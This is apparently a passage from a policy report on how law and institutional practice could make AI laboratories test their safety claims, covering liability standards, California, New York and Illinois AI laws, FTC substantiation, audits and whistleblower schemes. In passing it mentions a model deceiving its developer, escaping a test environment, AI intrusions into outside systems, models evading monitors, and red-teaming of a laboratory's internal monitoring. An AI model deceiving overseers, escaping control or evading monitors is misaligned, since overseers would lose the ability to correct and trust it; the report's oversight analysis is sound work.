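If a laboratory announces that "our model cannot meaningfully help build a weapon" and this turns out to be false, the law could use any of four standards to decide whether to punish the laboratory. Under a knowledge standard, the laboratory is liable only if it knew the statement was false. Under recklessness, it is also liable if it knew of a serious risk that the statement was false. Under negligence, it is liable if reasonable care would have revealed the truth. Under strict liability, it is liable simply because the statement was false.

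| What the laboratory did before speaking | Knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in its own tests that the model could help | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Cancelled a test after its biologists warned of the danger | Usually not liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Had no warning and ran no test | Not liable | Usually not liable | Liable | Liable |
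| Tested carefully and found nothing | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

Only a negligence standard separates the laboratory that tested carefully from all the others. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court made ignorance a weaker defence under the knowledge standard by holding that people count as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. That rule would cover a manager who wrote "don't run this, it will fail", but would rarely cover the heater company's manager, who had a respectable reason for approving the shorter test.

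California has long used more than one standard for untrue statements in advertising. Its general advertising law, as summarised in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2313* (2014), covers untrue statements that a speaker should have known to be untrue "by the exercise of reasonable care". Its rule on property advertisements, *Business and Professions Code § 17530*, covers only a statement "which is known to be untrue" and which the seller makes with intent to mislead. A seller who wrongly advertised a house's foundations as sound without ever inspecting them could break the first rule but not the second.

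### The state bans on false statements

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, forbids AI developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their most advanced models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

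The exception protects an honest mistake only if it was also reasonable, so it would not cover an executive who sincerely believed that the model was harmless but had no good grounds for it. This is close to a negligence standard, and a record of careful testing would be the natural defence. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added the exception while amending the bill, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lower penalty gives laboratories less reason to avoid careless mistakes.

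New York's law changed in a similar way. National Law Review describes a version under which developers "shall not knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in the required documents. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops "knowingly" and uses California's ban and exception. A laboratory that tests nothing was therefore safer from liability under the earlier wording. Illinois uses the same ban and exception in *SB0315*, usually called SB 315.

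| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

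These bans cover only some of what laboratories say. A risk is catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The bans cover the example statement if it concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but not a claim that a chatbot is good for lonely teenagers. The risk must also be "foreseeable", so a laboratory that never studied a hazard might argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

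Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, but they decide most of its contents. California requires them to describe how they "approach" matters such as capability thresholds and outside testing, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" these matters. All three states can fine developers for breaking their frameworks, which gives developers a reason to promise little. California and New York also require developers to publish summaries of the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, including the results, when they release a model. Developers may have no assessment to summarise for a hazard that their framework omits.

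Laboratories must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally, normally every three months. Officials keep the summaries confidential, which makes finding something alarming less damaging, because a laboratory can tell the government without immediately contradicting itself in public. However, the duty covers "any assessment" that exists, so a laboratory could comply while assessing little.

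Only the state attorneys general can seek penalties for false statements. No one has faced a penalty in New York or Illinois because neither state's law is in force yet. If the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex reached a California court, the judge might have to decide whether OpenAI's narrow reading of its own framework was reasonable. That decision would begin to clarify how much checking the exception requires.

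### When the reporting clock starts

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. A company with poor monitoring discovers incidents late, so it can report them late without missing the deadline. New York gives 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois uses only the second test. Managers in New York and Illinois therefore can't delay a report by avoiding a formal conclusion, but they can still delay it by not collecting the facts.

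The definition of an incident is also narrow. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer counts without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI would therefore probably not have had to report its intrusions into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, regardless of when it discovered them.

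A federal bill would go further. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan want large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a non-lawyer's reading of their FRONTIER Act, concludes that the bill would require a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. On that reading, a model's escape from its test environment would count.

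### Audits and protected employees

Illinois alone requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

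An audit could expose a laboratory that skipped a test it had promised. But the auditor checks whether the laboratory followed the law and its own framework, and does not certify that the model is safe. Akerman, a law firm, compares this to securities law, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves buyers to judge them. A laboratory with a weak framework could pass every year, just as a chemical plant could earn certification without reducing its pollution.

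Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It recommends reviewing the role of legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. The advice is ordinary, but tobacco companies used privilege to keep research out of court. If a laboratory routes its most worrying studies through lawyers, an auditor may have to argue about whether access to "all materials reasonably necessary" includes those studies.

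Employees may know about a missing test before an auditor does. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. This protection does not cover reports to a newspaper. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported the problem.

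These protections work better when a company breaks a promise than when it lacks knowledge of a danger. An engineer who learns that her managers cancelled a test required by the framework can report a violation. If the framework never mentioned the test, she must have reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a specific danger, and the cancelled test might have been the only way to get that information. The engineer with eleven browned heaters would have been in this position. Illinois has nearly identical protections. New York's amended act has none, although National Law Review's summary of the earlier version lists a ban on retaliation.

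### The duty to have evidence before making a claim

US advertising law deals with the knowledge problem most directly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its substantiation doctrine, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, and the FTC does not need to prove that the claim is false. A company that says without evidence that its heater is safe to leave on overnight has broken the law, even if the heater turns out to be safe.

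The FTC set out the doctrine in 1972 in a case about Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment made by Pfizer. It dismissed the complaint but established that advertisers need adequate support for a claim before they make it. Its 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation requires "a reasonable basis for advertising claims before they are disseminated". If an advertisement specifies its evidence, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that evidence. Otherwise the FTC weighs six factors, which could apply to the statement about weapons as follows.

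| Factor | Application to "our model cannot meaningfully help build a weapon" |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | A specific claim about safety, which customers cannot check |
| Type of product | Powerful, widely available and often updated |
| Consequences if the claim is false | Possibly many deaths |
| Benefits if the claim is true | Customers can use a helpful model with less worry |
| Cost of obtaining evidence | High for human trials, lower for expert testing |
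| What experts consider reasonable | Disputed, and changing with each generation of models |

The first three factors favour requiring strong evidence. The last is the hardest to apply, because in Anthropic's "grey zone" honest experts cannot agree even after a large trial. The doctrine would still be useful there, because a laboratory that couldn't support "cannot meaningfully help" would have to use a weaker claim that it might be able to support, such as "our testers found no meaningful help in these tasks".

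The FTC has applied the doctrine to AI products. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate. The commission alleged that independent testing found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose text. The doctrine is harder to apply to claims about catastrophic risk, which has no comparable score and can't be estimated through repeated trials.

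The FTC would also face legal obstacles. It protects consumers, and a claim is deceptive only if it could affect their decisions. The commission presumes that health and safety claims do, but the likely victims of a weapon are not the laboratory's customers. A laboratory could also argue that a system card is a technical report rather than an advertisement. That argument would be weaker if its sales staff sent the card to business customers, and weaker still if the claim appeared on a product page. The FTC would find it much harder to act against testimony to Congress. It also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of its general ban on deceptive claims, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

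### Free speech and vague words

American courts do not give misleading commercial speech constitutional protection, so the substantiation doctrine has survived free-speech challenges. In a 2015 case about POM Wonderful's health claims for its juice, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's demand for clinical evidence but rejected a blanket requirement of two randomised trials. Regulators could therefore probably require evidence for an AI laboratory's sales claims, but they would have to justify the amount of evidence they required.

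The state bans are more vulnerable to this objection because they cover more than advertising. An executive who writes in a newspaper that fears of AI catastrophe are exaggerated is taking part in a public debate. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that even a deliberate lie can be constitutionally protected. A state could reply that its ban covers only statements about the speaker's own models and safeguards, that the public depends on the company for facts about these, and that careful speakers have a defence.

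Laboratories could also object to the reports they must publish. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, because the reports compelled them to give opinions on controversial subjects. A laboratory's judgement that catastrophic risk is "acceptable" might be seen as a similar opinion. The number of universal jailbreaks that testers found looks much more like an ordinary fact, so a duty to publish test results would be easier to defend than a duty to publish judgements about risk.

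Courts already apply the word "reasonable" to doctors and engineers, and they judge new practices by asking what competent people in the field would have done. Critics can fairly say that nobody knows what "reasonable under the circumstances" means for a technology as new as AI, but the uncertainty should shrink as laboratories agree on tests. Until then, cautious lawyers may advise laboratories to say nothing about the risks that experts understand least.

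### Securities law and European law

US securities law contains all of these standards. Investors who sue for fraud must generally prove knowledge or recklessness. The regulator can bring some cases for negligence, as it did against Boeing. A company that sells shares using a registration statement with a material falsehood is liable to investors even if it was careful. For many predictions, an investor must show "actual knowledge" that they were false, so a company may face less legal risk if it has never checked whether its optimistic predictions are realistic.

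The Supreme Court closed part of this gap in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about opinions in registration statements. It gave the example of a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. Even if the belief is sincere, investors will assume that the company made some proper inquiry. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's statement "We believe this risk to be sufficiently minimized" would imply that it had looked for contrary evidence. OpenAI had done so and published what it found. The rule protects investors, and people outside the market cannot sue under it.

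The European Union relies less on policing what laboratories say. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". A laboratory must therefore look for danger even if it tells the public nothing. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Its signatories agree to give regulators a safety report when they release a model and to search for serious risks beyond a fixed list. Most American frameworks promise very little of this wider search. Meta declined to sign the code but still has to obey the act.

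Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026 for violations committed "intentionally or negligently" and for giving regulators misleading information. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a laboratory with revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

### The White House Accord

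On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that the accord created no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee.

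The accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has now agreed to do.

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that models are safe | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safeguards | End of December 2026 |
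| Adopt minimum internal standards for those safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to review its compliance | End of January 2027 |

These are promises about conduct, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor. It is harder to check what the auditor does, because the companies set no date for finishing the work. Under the accord, as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), auditors are to check whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could answer yes even if the monitoring system was never intended to catch a particular danger.

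The accord also leaves the companies free to decide what they tell the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If that summary is fair, the government encouraged companies to reassure the public on the same day that it obtained a promise of audits. Although the promises are voluntary, a company that falsely announced it had met a deadline could still face action by the FTC or under the state bans.

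### Would heavier penalties make laboratories say less?

Laws on safety claims could affect whether a laboratory tests those claims, depending on the legal standard. Suppose a safety claim would bring a laboratory $2 million in sales and has a 10 percent chance of being false. A test costs $0.5 million, exposes nine in ten false claims and never rejects a true one. The laboratory drops any claim that fails, and the authorities catch every violation.

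Without a fine, making a safety claim without testing it is worth $2 million to the laboratory. Testing first is worth 0.91 × 2 − 0.5, or $1.32 million, because the laboratory pays for the test and sometimes can't make the claim afterward. The table shows the laboratory's most profitable choice under different rules.

| The laboratory pays if | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $50 million | Fine of $500 million |
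|---|---|---|---|
| It knew the claim was false | Speaks untested | Speaks untested | Speaks untested |
| The claim was false and it had not tested | Speaks untested | Tests, then speaks | Tests, then speaks |
| The claim was false | Speaks untested | Tests, then speaks | Says nothing |
| It had not tested, whether or not the claim was false | Tests, then speaks | Tests, then speaks | Tests, then speaks |

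Under a knowledge standard, no fine gives the laboratory a reason to test. Strict liability works until the fine is so large that even a 1 percent chance of an undetected error is too expensive, at which point even a careful laboratory stops making safety claims. A negligence standard (second row) avoids this problem because testing is a complete defence, but the fine must exceed $6.8 million to change the laboratory's behaviour. In this example, the maximum penalties in all three states would be too small unless prosecutors counted several violations or the laboratory feared the publicity.

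The last row is the FTC's rule with a fine added. Even a $1 million fine works because the laboratory pays it whenever it makes a claim without evidence, not only in the one case in ten when the claim is false. Legislators could therefore get more testing from a modest fine for unsupported claims than from a much larger one for false claims. They would need officials able to demand the evidence and judge it, and a company might run a weak test just to have something on file.

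A laboratory that must publish its risk assessments also has less reason to stay silent. One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that penalising bad-faith falsehoods does more good than harm if a law makes laboratories say enough about catastrophic risk. The commenter added that laboratories already had reasons to avoid the subject, and another replied that a company can always have more reason to avoid it.

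Large companies say little about some AI risks even without such penalties. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, mostly collected early in 2026. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The sample excluded unlisted laboratories, which may say more. Repeating the count after New York's and Illinois's laws take effect could show whether companies say less, especially if researchers separated documents the law requires from those companies publish voluntarily.

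## Practices that protect the search for risk from the need to reassure

Firms can protect the search for risks without a law requiring it. At the heater company, people who had to defend a safety assurance chose the test, graded the returned heaters and decided who saw the engineer's memo. Hospitals, airlines, power companies and NASA have tried giving such decisions to other people, or making them before anyone knows which answer will be embarrassing.

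### Choosing the test before seeing the result

Medical researchers register a clinical trial by entering its plan in a public database before they have the results. The plan names a primary outcome, the measure they will use to judge the treatment. This stops them from deciding what counts as success after seeing the data. A researcher who measures ten unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one apparent benefit.

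Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large US government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none were registered in advance, and 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials were registered in advance, and only 2 (8 percent) found such a benefit. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so nearly half might have reported a success without registration.

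Registration became universal in this group all at once, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparisons as the cause, since about 60 percent of the trials in both periods used a placebo. But they note that approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998. Null results can also become more common for other reasons. In 35 fertility trials examined in *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology*, null results rose from 60 percent in 2010–2015 to 75 percent in 2021–2025 while the trials grew much larger, though only five of the trials came from the first period.

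Registration doesn't oblige anyone to run a trial, and researchers may still withhold the result. *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials* lists not publishing as one of seven common responses to a disappointing finding.

A stated rule is also of little use if nobody can check when the firm applied it. Chubu Electric, a Japanese utility that wanted to restart two reactors, told regulators that it had generated 20 sets of simulated earthquake waves and used the set closest to the average. But Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that employees first picked the set they wanted and then chose 19 others that made it look average. Outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. This would have been much harder if Chubu had filed all 20 sets with the regulator before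 choosing one.

### Registering a test for dangerous abilities

A drug company usually hopes its trial will find an effect, while an AI laboratory testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find nothing. A weak test therefore helps the laboratory get the result it wants. Suppose the laboratory has five tests of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, each using different prompts and tools, and each with an 80 percent chance of exposing a dangerous model. The table shows how the laboratory's rule for reading the results affects its chance of error, assuming the tests fail independently.

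| Rule | Chance of passing a dangerous model | Chance of flagging a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| Run all five, then rely on the most reassuring | 67% | Almost zero |
| Commit to one test beforehand | 20% | 5% |
| Commit beforehand to act if any of the five finds danger | 0.03% | 23% |

The figures in the last column assume that each test wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless models. The 0.03 percent figure is too optimistic, because tests written by one team tend to miss the same problems. Still, the laboratory can make a dangerous model more than three times as likely to pass by choosing among its tests after running them.

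A registered plan would need to name the model version, the tasks, the tools and time allowed, and the score that counts as dangerous. It should also state what the laboratory will do if the result is unclear. If OpenAI had recorded in advance exactly when its safeguards against sabotage applied, it would have found it harder to explain its narrower reading in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The laboratory should also show that its test can find the danger, for instance by running it on a model trained to have the dangerous ability. Registering the heater company's 200-hour test would have achieved nothing, because that test could not find the danger. Publishing the tasks could help attackers, so the laboratory could deposit them with an auditor and publish only a digital fingerprint, a short code that would reveal any later change to the tasks.

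Routine testing also makes a test less likely to be read as a sign of doubt, because a laboratory that gives every model the same tests isn't singling out the latest one. Merck's executives disliked the message that merely running a heart trial would send.

### Giving risk assessors independent authority

After the Fukushima accident, TEPCO created a second route for warnings to reach its directors. It planned a Nuclear Safety Oversight Office of about 20 people, with a quarter from outside the company and roughly two based at each plant. The office's staff could see internal information and attend meetings on nuclear safety, and they reported to the board instead of to the managers they monitored.

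The company also announced 24 posts for risk communicators, who would tell managers which risks to disclose. Managers had to seek their opinions on major decisions and respond to them. The communicators started from the premise that "there is no absolute safety (zero risk) in nuclear", which an engineer can accept while proposing a watertight door.

TEPCO had already learned that people can lose influence when they are made more independent. After a data scandal in 2006, it made the engineers responsible for reactor safety full-time and let them report to the president without going through the plant manager. But they now had no staff or budget, and found it harder to make themselves heard. The 2013 plan therefore called for senior people to fill these jobs and work with the oversight office.

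In January 2017, an outside committee monitoring TEPCO's reforms praised the oversight office. It concluded that the principles of reform "have been embedded in the organization", according to World Nuclear News' *Advisory committee reports on Tepco's self-assessment*. About two weeks later, TEPCO failed, by its own admission, to give regulators a clear explanation about an earthquake-resistant emergency building at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. The company had run a simulation of the building in 2014. Japan Press Weekly's *Niigata governor criticizes TEPCO for lying about data* (2017) reported that the local governor accused the company of disregarding flaws in its effort to restart the plant.

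More serious failures followed at the same plant. TEPCO's *Summary of the Improvement Action Report on Unauthorized ID Card Use* (2021) describes how an operator who couldn't find his identity card took a colleague's and reached the main control room. Guards noticed that he looked different from the photograph but let him through. Some guards said that TEPCO employees had complained to them and that it was hard to speak up.

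Staff had also left broken intrusion detectors unrepaired for long periods, thinking that other surveillance was good enough. TEPCO's internal auditors noted the slow repairs in the 2017 financial year but did not press for faster ones or follow up in the next year's audit. World Nuclear News' *Security lapses impact Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restart* reported that the regulator, the NRA, gave the lapses a preliminary rating of "red", the worst of four levels. The NRA barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant until December 2023.

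These were security failures, and nothing in TEPCO's account suggests that anyone neglected the detectors to protect a claim of absolute safety. They do show that a second route for warnings is of little use if the people who handle them don't insist on an answer.

The evidence that the old assurances returned is better for government. In *Risk Communication for Radiation Hazards*, Sekiya argues that Japan is rebuilding its "safety myth" through its evacuation plans. According to a former official who spoke to him, regulators had told the public that almost no radioactive material would escape in any accident, and disaster plans assumed the same. The stricter rules after Fukushima made this assumption easier to defend. Planners also did not estimate the economic damage from another accident, although the government had put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen.

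TEPCO has begun to use its critics' visits to reassure the public. Its *International Observers and Nuclear Safety at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa* says that independent assessments "have validated" the plant's progress.

NASA's reforms after the Columbia accident dealt more directly with how people classify hazards. The accident board recommended a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or launch dates. It would decide what counted as an anomaly, and only it could waive a technical requirement. NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to run independent tests and analyses, and later gave engineers outside the shuttle programme formal authority over technical standards.

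In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went safely. Their objection had reached the person making the decision, but they could not stop the launch.

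The shuttle made 22 flights after the Columbia accident without losing a crew. Like the 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident, these are too few to show how safe the shuttle was or whether the new bodies made it safer.

### Protecting people who report problems

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

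The FAA responded with a national reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began running it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports, and NASA's analysts remove the names before sharing them. The scheme makes it less risky to pass on a warning, the step at which the heater engineer's memo went astray.

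Its immunity is limited. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except for accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will normally waive the penalty for someone who reported it within ten days, as long as the mistake was inadvertent and the person has had no violation in the previous five years. It can still put the violation on record.

These rules also bias the reports. A pilot who thinks a controller saw him leave his assigned altitude has more reason to file a report than a pilot whose mistake nobody noticed. NASA therefore warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which shows that people use the system but doesn't measure how many accidents the system prevents. The number of reports could rise because flying has become more dangerous or because more people trust NASA.

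A similar scheme for AI could accept a report of a cancelled test without asking the employee to show that anyone broke the law. Employees would be harder to keep anonymous, because only a few laboratories build the most capable models and a handful of people may know about any one test. The organisation running the scheme could wait until it had similar reports from several laboratories before publishing, though this would delay urgent warnings.

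Chubu's case suggests that such reports can lead regulators to act. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reported that regulators suspended their review of Chubu's application to restart reactors after an investigation that began with a whistleblower's tip. Chubu had applied about ten years earlier, and senior managers had harshly reprimanded the team seeking the permit for taking so long. The reprimands may have pushed the team towards falsifying data.

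### Bringing in outside auditors

An auditor can interrupt the process later, when a firm bases a new assurance on its own records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with access to confidential information check what AI laboratories say about safety and security. The auditors would also judge laboratories against industry standards, so a laboratory could not avoid scrutiny of a hazard by saying nothing about it.

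| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly how one system behaves, relying heavily on what the company provides | Starting point for all frontier AI; the best of current practice |
| 2 | More about risks across the company, with more confidential access and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced laboratories |
| 3 | More still, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
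| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Auditors might examine a model's internal workings, its training, the records of safety decisions and how the company divides its computing power. They would also interview staff, who could tell them about a test that managers turned down. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only checking those the company chose. To protect secrets, the company could let only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on its premises.

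An audit conclusion would lapse automatically if an important assumption behind it no longer held, for example because the company had changed the model. This would make it harder for the company to keep advertising an old result.

The most obvious conflict of interest is that the company usually pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. They also want new ways of paying auditors and a body to audit the auditors. Several members of the group work for organisations that test AI models or could sell such audits, which gives them relevant experience but also a stake in the proposal. The proposal dates from January 2026, and nobody has yet measured whether such audits make laboratories search harder for danger.

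A training case published by H2Tools shows how an audit can fail after the auditors have done their job. While a company was selling a large chemical plant, its corporate auditors found 35 problems there, which was not an unusual number. Managers and company lawyers pressed the lead auditor to drop some findings or soften the wording. He refused, and his boss took over the report. Brundage and colleagues would allow a company to correct factual errors in a draft but not to influence the conclusions. To enforce this, the auditor could give the board the first draft and a list of every change the company requested.

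### Asking about models used inside laboratories

A laboratory can use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. State laws already require large developers to send officials summaries of their risk assessments of this use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) suggests specific questions, some of which a laboratory could answer only by measuring something.

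| Subject | Example of what a laboratory would disclose |
|---|---|
| Abilities | How the model scores on tests of AI research and programming |
| Use | What share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | Whether staff have tried to make the model fool its monitors |
| Governance | Who may use the model, and for what |

The list covers models that do sensitive work inside the laboratory, even if customers can use them too. Charnock and colleagues propose that laboratories publish general summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Full publication could reveal business secrets, help a misaligned model evade its safeguards, or encourage rivals to automate their own research faster.

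Outside scrutiny has already found problems in internal safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the research organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

They also argue that finding a worrying use of a model is ultimately in a laboratory's interest, because the laboratory can then fix the problem before it causes an incident. The earlier calculation suggests that this is true only if an incident is likely enough, or if disclosure would do the laboratory little enough harm. Otherwise, a laboratory may prefer to give a vague answer. A regulator could reduce this temptation by accepting "we have not measured this" as an honest answer and asking again three months later.

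### Rewriting "our model is safe"

A firm can also make its assurance easier to withdraw. "Our model is safe" covers every use and every danger indefinitely, so almost any bad result contradicts it. A laboratory could instead specify the uses, dangers and time period its assurance covers.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Use | "This applies to version 4.1 on our website, with its usual safeguards." |
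| Test | "Outside biologists gave it 200 tasks involved in making a biological weapon. It gave dangerous help on none." |
| Uncertainty | "If these tasks are typical, it probably gives such help less than 1.5 percent of the time. We did not test what a team could achieve over several months." |
| Date | "The tests ended on 1 December 2026. This statement lapses on 1 June 2027 unless we repeat them." |
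| Withdrawal | "We will withdraw it within three days if our auditor confirms that the model has given such help." |

The 1.5 percent figure comes from the number of tasks. If the model gave dangerous help 1.5 percent of the time, it would have about a 5 percent chance of giving none in 200 independent tasks.

If a new test finds that the model gives dangerous help, the laboratory must still withdraw its statement, but it will be doing what it promised to do in that case. It can leave its statements about other versions and dangers in place. Customers have had notice that the statement might end, so they can plan for it. These practices should make a retraction less damaging to the laboratory, although nobody has measured by how much.

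The heater calculation shows how much difference this could make. It includes a hazard with a 10 percent chance of existing and, if it exists, a 15 percent chance of causing an accident.

| What the company has told the public | Value of the safety study |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| "Safe to leave on overnight", which costs 150 to retract | −6.75 |
| A conditional statement, which costs 30 to withdraw after a test but 150 after an accident | 5.25 |
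| A statement that lapses without a new test, if losing it costs 30 either way | 33 |

The expiry date matters most. A company can keep an open-ended claim by not testing. If the claim has an expiry date, the company is certain to lose 30 if it doesn't test, but has only a 10 percent chance of losing it if it does. The assurance then gives the company a reason to look for danger, because it adds 0.9 × 30, or 27, to the 6 that the study was worth before the company made the claim.

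The statement has to name the test, or the company could renew it every year with another 200-hour run. A firm could also write a withdrawal condition that nothing is likely to meet, or avoid recording the evidence that would meet it, so an auditor should decide whether the condition has been met. The careful wording will do little good if the sales department shortens it to "independently tested and safe".

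### Alarm and less candid rivals

Executives may fear that such a statement will frighten people, and sometimes it will. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues reported experiments with more than 13,000 people in Denmark and the United States. Openly describing a COVID-19 vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered their trust. A laboratory that replaced a vague assurance with an account of a model's dangers might therefore lose some customers, though the assurance may have been attracting fewer customers than the laboratory thought.

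The aftermath of the Fukushima accident shows that both reassurance and careful wording can go wrong. Sekiya describes how an expert emphasised safety in a lecture to the villagers of Iitate on 25 March 2011. Several weeks later the government designated the whole village for evacuation, and some people in the region came to distrust the experts. The government's chief spokesman, Yukio Edano, caused lasting anxiety by repeating that the radiation would have "no immediate effect". He was trying to be accurate, since nobody yet knew the effect of long exposure, but many people took him to mean that they would fall ill later. He might have caused less alarm by saying what officials had measured, what they did not know and when they expected to know more.

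The worry about rivals is harder to answer. If one heater's box lists the limits of its test and the box beside it is labelled "Totally safe", some shoppers will buy the second heater. If only one firm is candid, it may lose sales to a rival that has tested nothing, and its managers may reasonably object that their honesty has made shoppers less safe.

Large customers can help because they have time to read beyond a firm's brief assurances. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy and insist that the companies carry insurance for AI risks. Insurers could then charge less for models with well-supported safety statements. Ordinary customers need more protection, since they are unlikely to compare test reports. Regulators could require every laboratory to use the same form of statement, with an expiry date and a space for what it had not tested.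 A less candid laboratory would then have to leave the space blank where customers could see it, or risk a penalty for filling it in falsely.
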